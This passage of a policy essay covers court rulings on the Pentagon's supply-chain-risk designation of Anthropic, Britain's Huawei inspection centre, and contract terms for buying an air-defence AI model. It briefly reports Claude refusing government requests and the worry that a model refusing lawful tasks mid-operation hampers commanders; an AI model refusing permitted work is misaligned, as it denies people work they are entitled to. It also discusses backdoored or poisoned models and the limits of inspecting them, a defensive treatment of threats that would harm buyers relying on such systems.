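The designation rested on two statutes with different wording. One concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and in August a federal court in California set aside the designation under that law. Judge Rita Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model and concluded that the government wanted to punish the company for criticising it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

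The 2018 act is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under this act. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training Claude to have restrictions as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

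The Pentagon has a serious practical point. If a model refuses a lawful task in the middle of an operation, knowing that the refusal was principled does little to help the commander. The court also cited reported instances of Claude refusing government requests, though Anthropic had since resolved them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, argued that "manipulate", like the words around it, should mean something hostile or deceptive, not the open enforcement of contract terms. Seventeen former national security officials objected in October that the department had announced its decision first and supplied the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The National Law Review warns that, under the majority's reading, any supplier that can send updates or cut off a customer for not paying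 could count as a risk.

The dispute was openly about the restrictions, and none of this evidence concerned hidden behaviour. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. An allied ministry that saw Anthropic on an American list of supply chain risks would learn of a dispute over permitted uses, but not whether the weights contained a backdoor.

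The California judgment remains in force, but so does the designation under the 2018 act (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

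### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain spent a decade trying to inspect a distrusted supplier instead of banning it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei owned and paid for it, but the staff were security-cleared British nationals who could examine the source code of equipment bound for British telephone networks. From 2014 an oversight board with members from government, Huawei and the telecoms industry reported on its work each year.

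The inspectors found many problems with Huawei's software. The board's 2019 report described one product that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. With so many copies, engineers could easily fix a flaw in one and miss it in another. Huawei's process for building software from source code was also so disorderly that inspectors generally could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. From 2018 the board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks.

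Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects to poor engineering by Huawei, not to interference by the Chinese state. The defects made the equipment easier for anyone to attack. Many politicians were looking for malice, and inspection could not rule it out, since a deliberate weakness can look like a careless mistake.

In July 2020 the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered them to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, rather than any discovery at Banbury. The sanctions would have forced the company to redesign its products with unfamiliar parts.

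A similar centre for the air-defence model could use a hash to check that the weights in service are the ones it tested. Inspectors would face the Banbury problem a step earlier, when they try to confirm that the data and program they examined produced those weights. With ordinary software, a well-run company can let inspectors rebuild the product and compare the results, but rebuilding a model means repeating its training.

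A model would also be harder to read than source code. The Banbury inspectors could count copies of a software library and point to bad lines of code, which a centre with only a model's weights could not do. The centre would also need the training data, reward function and simulator, and staff who understand radar as well as machine learning.

Huawei accepted inspection because it wanted access to the British market. A mid-sized state buying software for four batteries has less to offer, and the supplier's government might refuse to let foreign inspectors see military data. Several buyers of the same model could share an inspection centre, so the supplier would risk losing more sales by refusing.

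### What a contract can require

The ministry has the most leverage before it signs a contract. Goussac and Boulanin advise states to write their requirements for responsible AI into the specification before inviting bids, because adding them later is costly. Proofs of training especially need to be specified early, because a supplier has to begin them before it trains the model. Goussac and Boulanin also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and testing protocols.

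For the air-defence model, the main terms could be:

| Term | What the ministry should receive | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Data records | The source and version of each dataset, with a log of deletions | A malicious supplier can describe poisoned tracks falsely |
| Proof of training | Commitments to the data, reward, simulator and random numbers before training | The declared data may itself be poisoned |
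| Possession of the weights | The complete file, without obfuscation, on the ministry's servers | A search may miss a backdoor |
| Right to retrain | The training program and simulator, with continued support for a modified model | Retraining needs trusted data on raids |
| Notice of updates | A new hash, a list of changes and time to repeat the tests | Urgent repairs have to wait |
| Liability | Compensation and a free replacement after specified failures | Money cannot undo a missile strike |

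Official guidance supports some of these terms. In May 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand advised organisations to track where their AI data came from and to use digital signatures to authenticate changes. As with the G7's guidance on bills of materials, a supplier has to follow this advice only if a contract requires it.

In October 2026, the Pentagon issued model contract language to implement President Trump's order against "woke AI". It covers the accuracy and political neutrality of language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors may have to hand over model documentation, and that officials can ask about training and evaluations when the intended use is risky enough. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a notice of an apparent violation. Although its purpose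 is different, the ministry could borrow this structure and let a failed paired test trigger the notice. It would want an answer within hours and the right to suspend the model in the meantime.

A Senate bill introduced on 29 September would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that posed an acute national security risk, and to report known or suspected sabotage of their models. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover only companies that had at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and had either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that had. A small specialist that trained its own air-defence network would probably not be covered. The ministry could put the same reporting duty in its contract without waiting for legislation,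 and should extend it to the supplier's data brokers.

Updates are harder to fit into a contract because traditional procurement assumes a finished product that officials can test once and accept. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps changing the product, usually through a cloud platform. A ministry that buys the service gets improvements sooner but gives the supplier repeated opportunities to insert a backdoor. For air defence, the contract should let the ministry refuse an update and keep using the old version with full support.

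The supplier's liability should depend on what the model does, whatever the cause. If the contract paid out only for sabotage, the ministry would have to prove intent, which it cannot do from the weights. A better clause would list failures, such as ranking a listed missile below third place in more than 1% of agreed test raids, and make the supplier pay whether the cause was malice, poisoned training data or carelessness. The appeals court distinguished between what a company does and why it does it. That distinction is contentious as a reason for blacklisting, but it suits a warranty well.

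Having to pay compensation gives an honest supplier a reason to check its brokers and disclose known gaps. It will do little to deter a supplier working for a hostile government, which may pay the compensation itself or ignore the court judgment. If the ministry held part of the price in a bank in its own country, it could at least collect that money.

It is unclear how many buyers obtain such terms, because most defence contracts are secret. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states apply their responsible AI commitments when buying, and report that states are working on these questions separately, without a common vocabulary or shared lessons. An air-defence supplier negotiating with two ministries may therefore tell each that no other buyer has asked for the training records.
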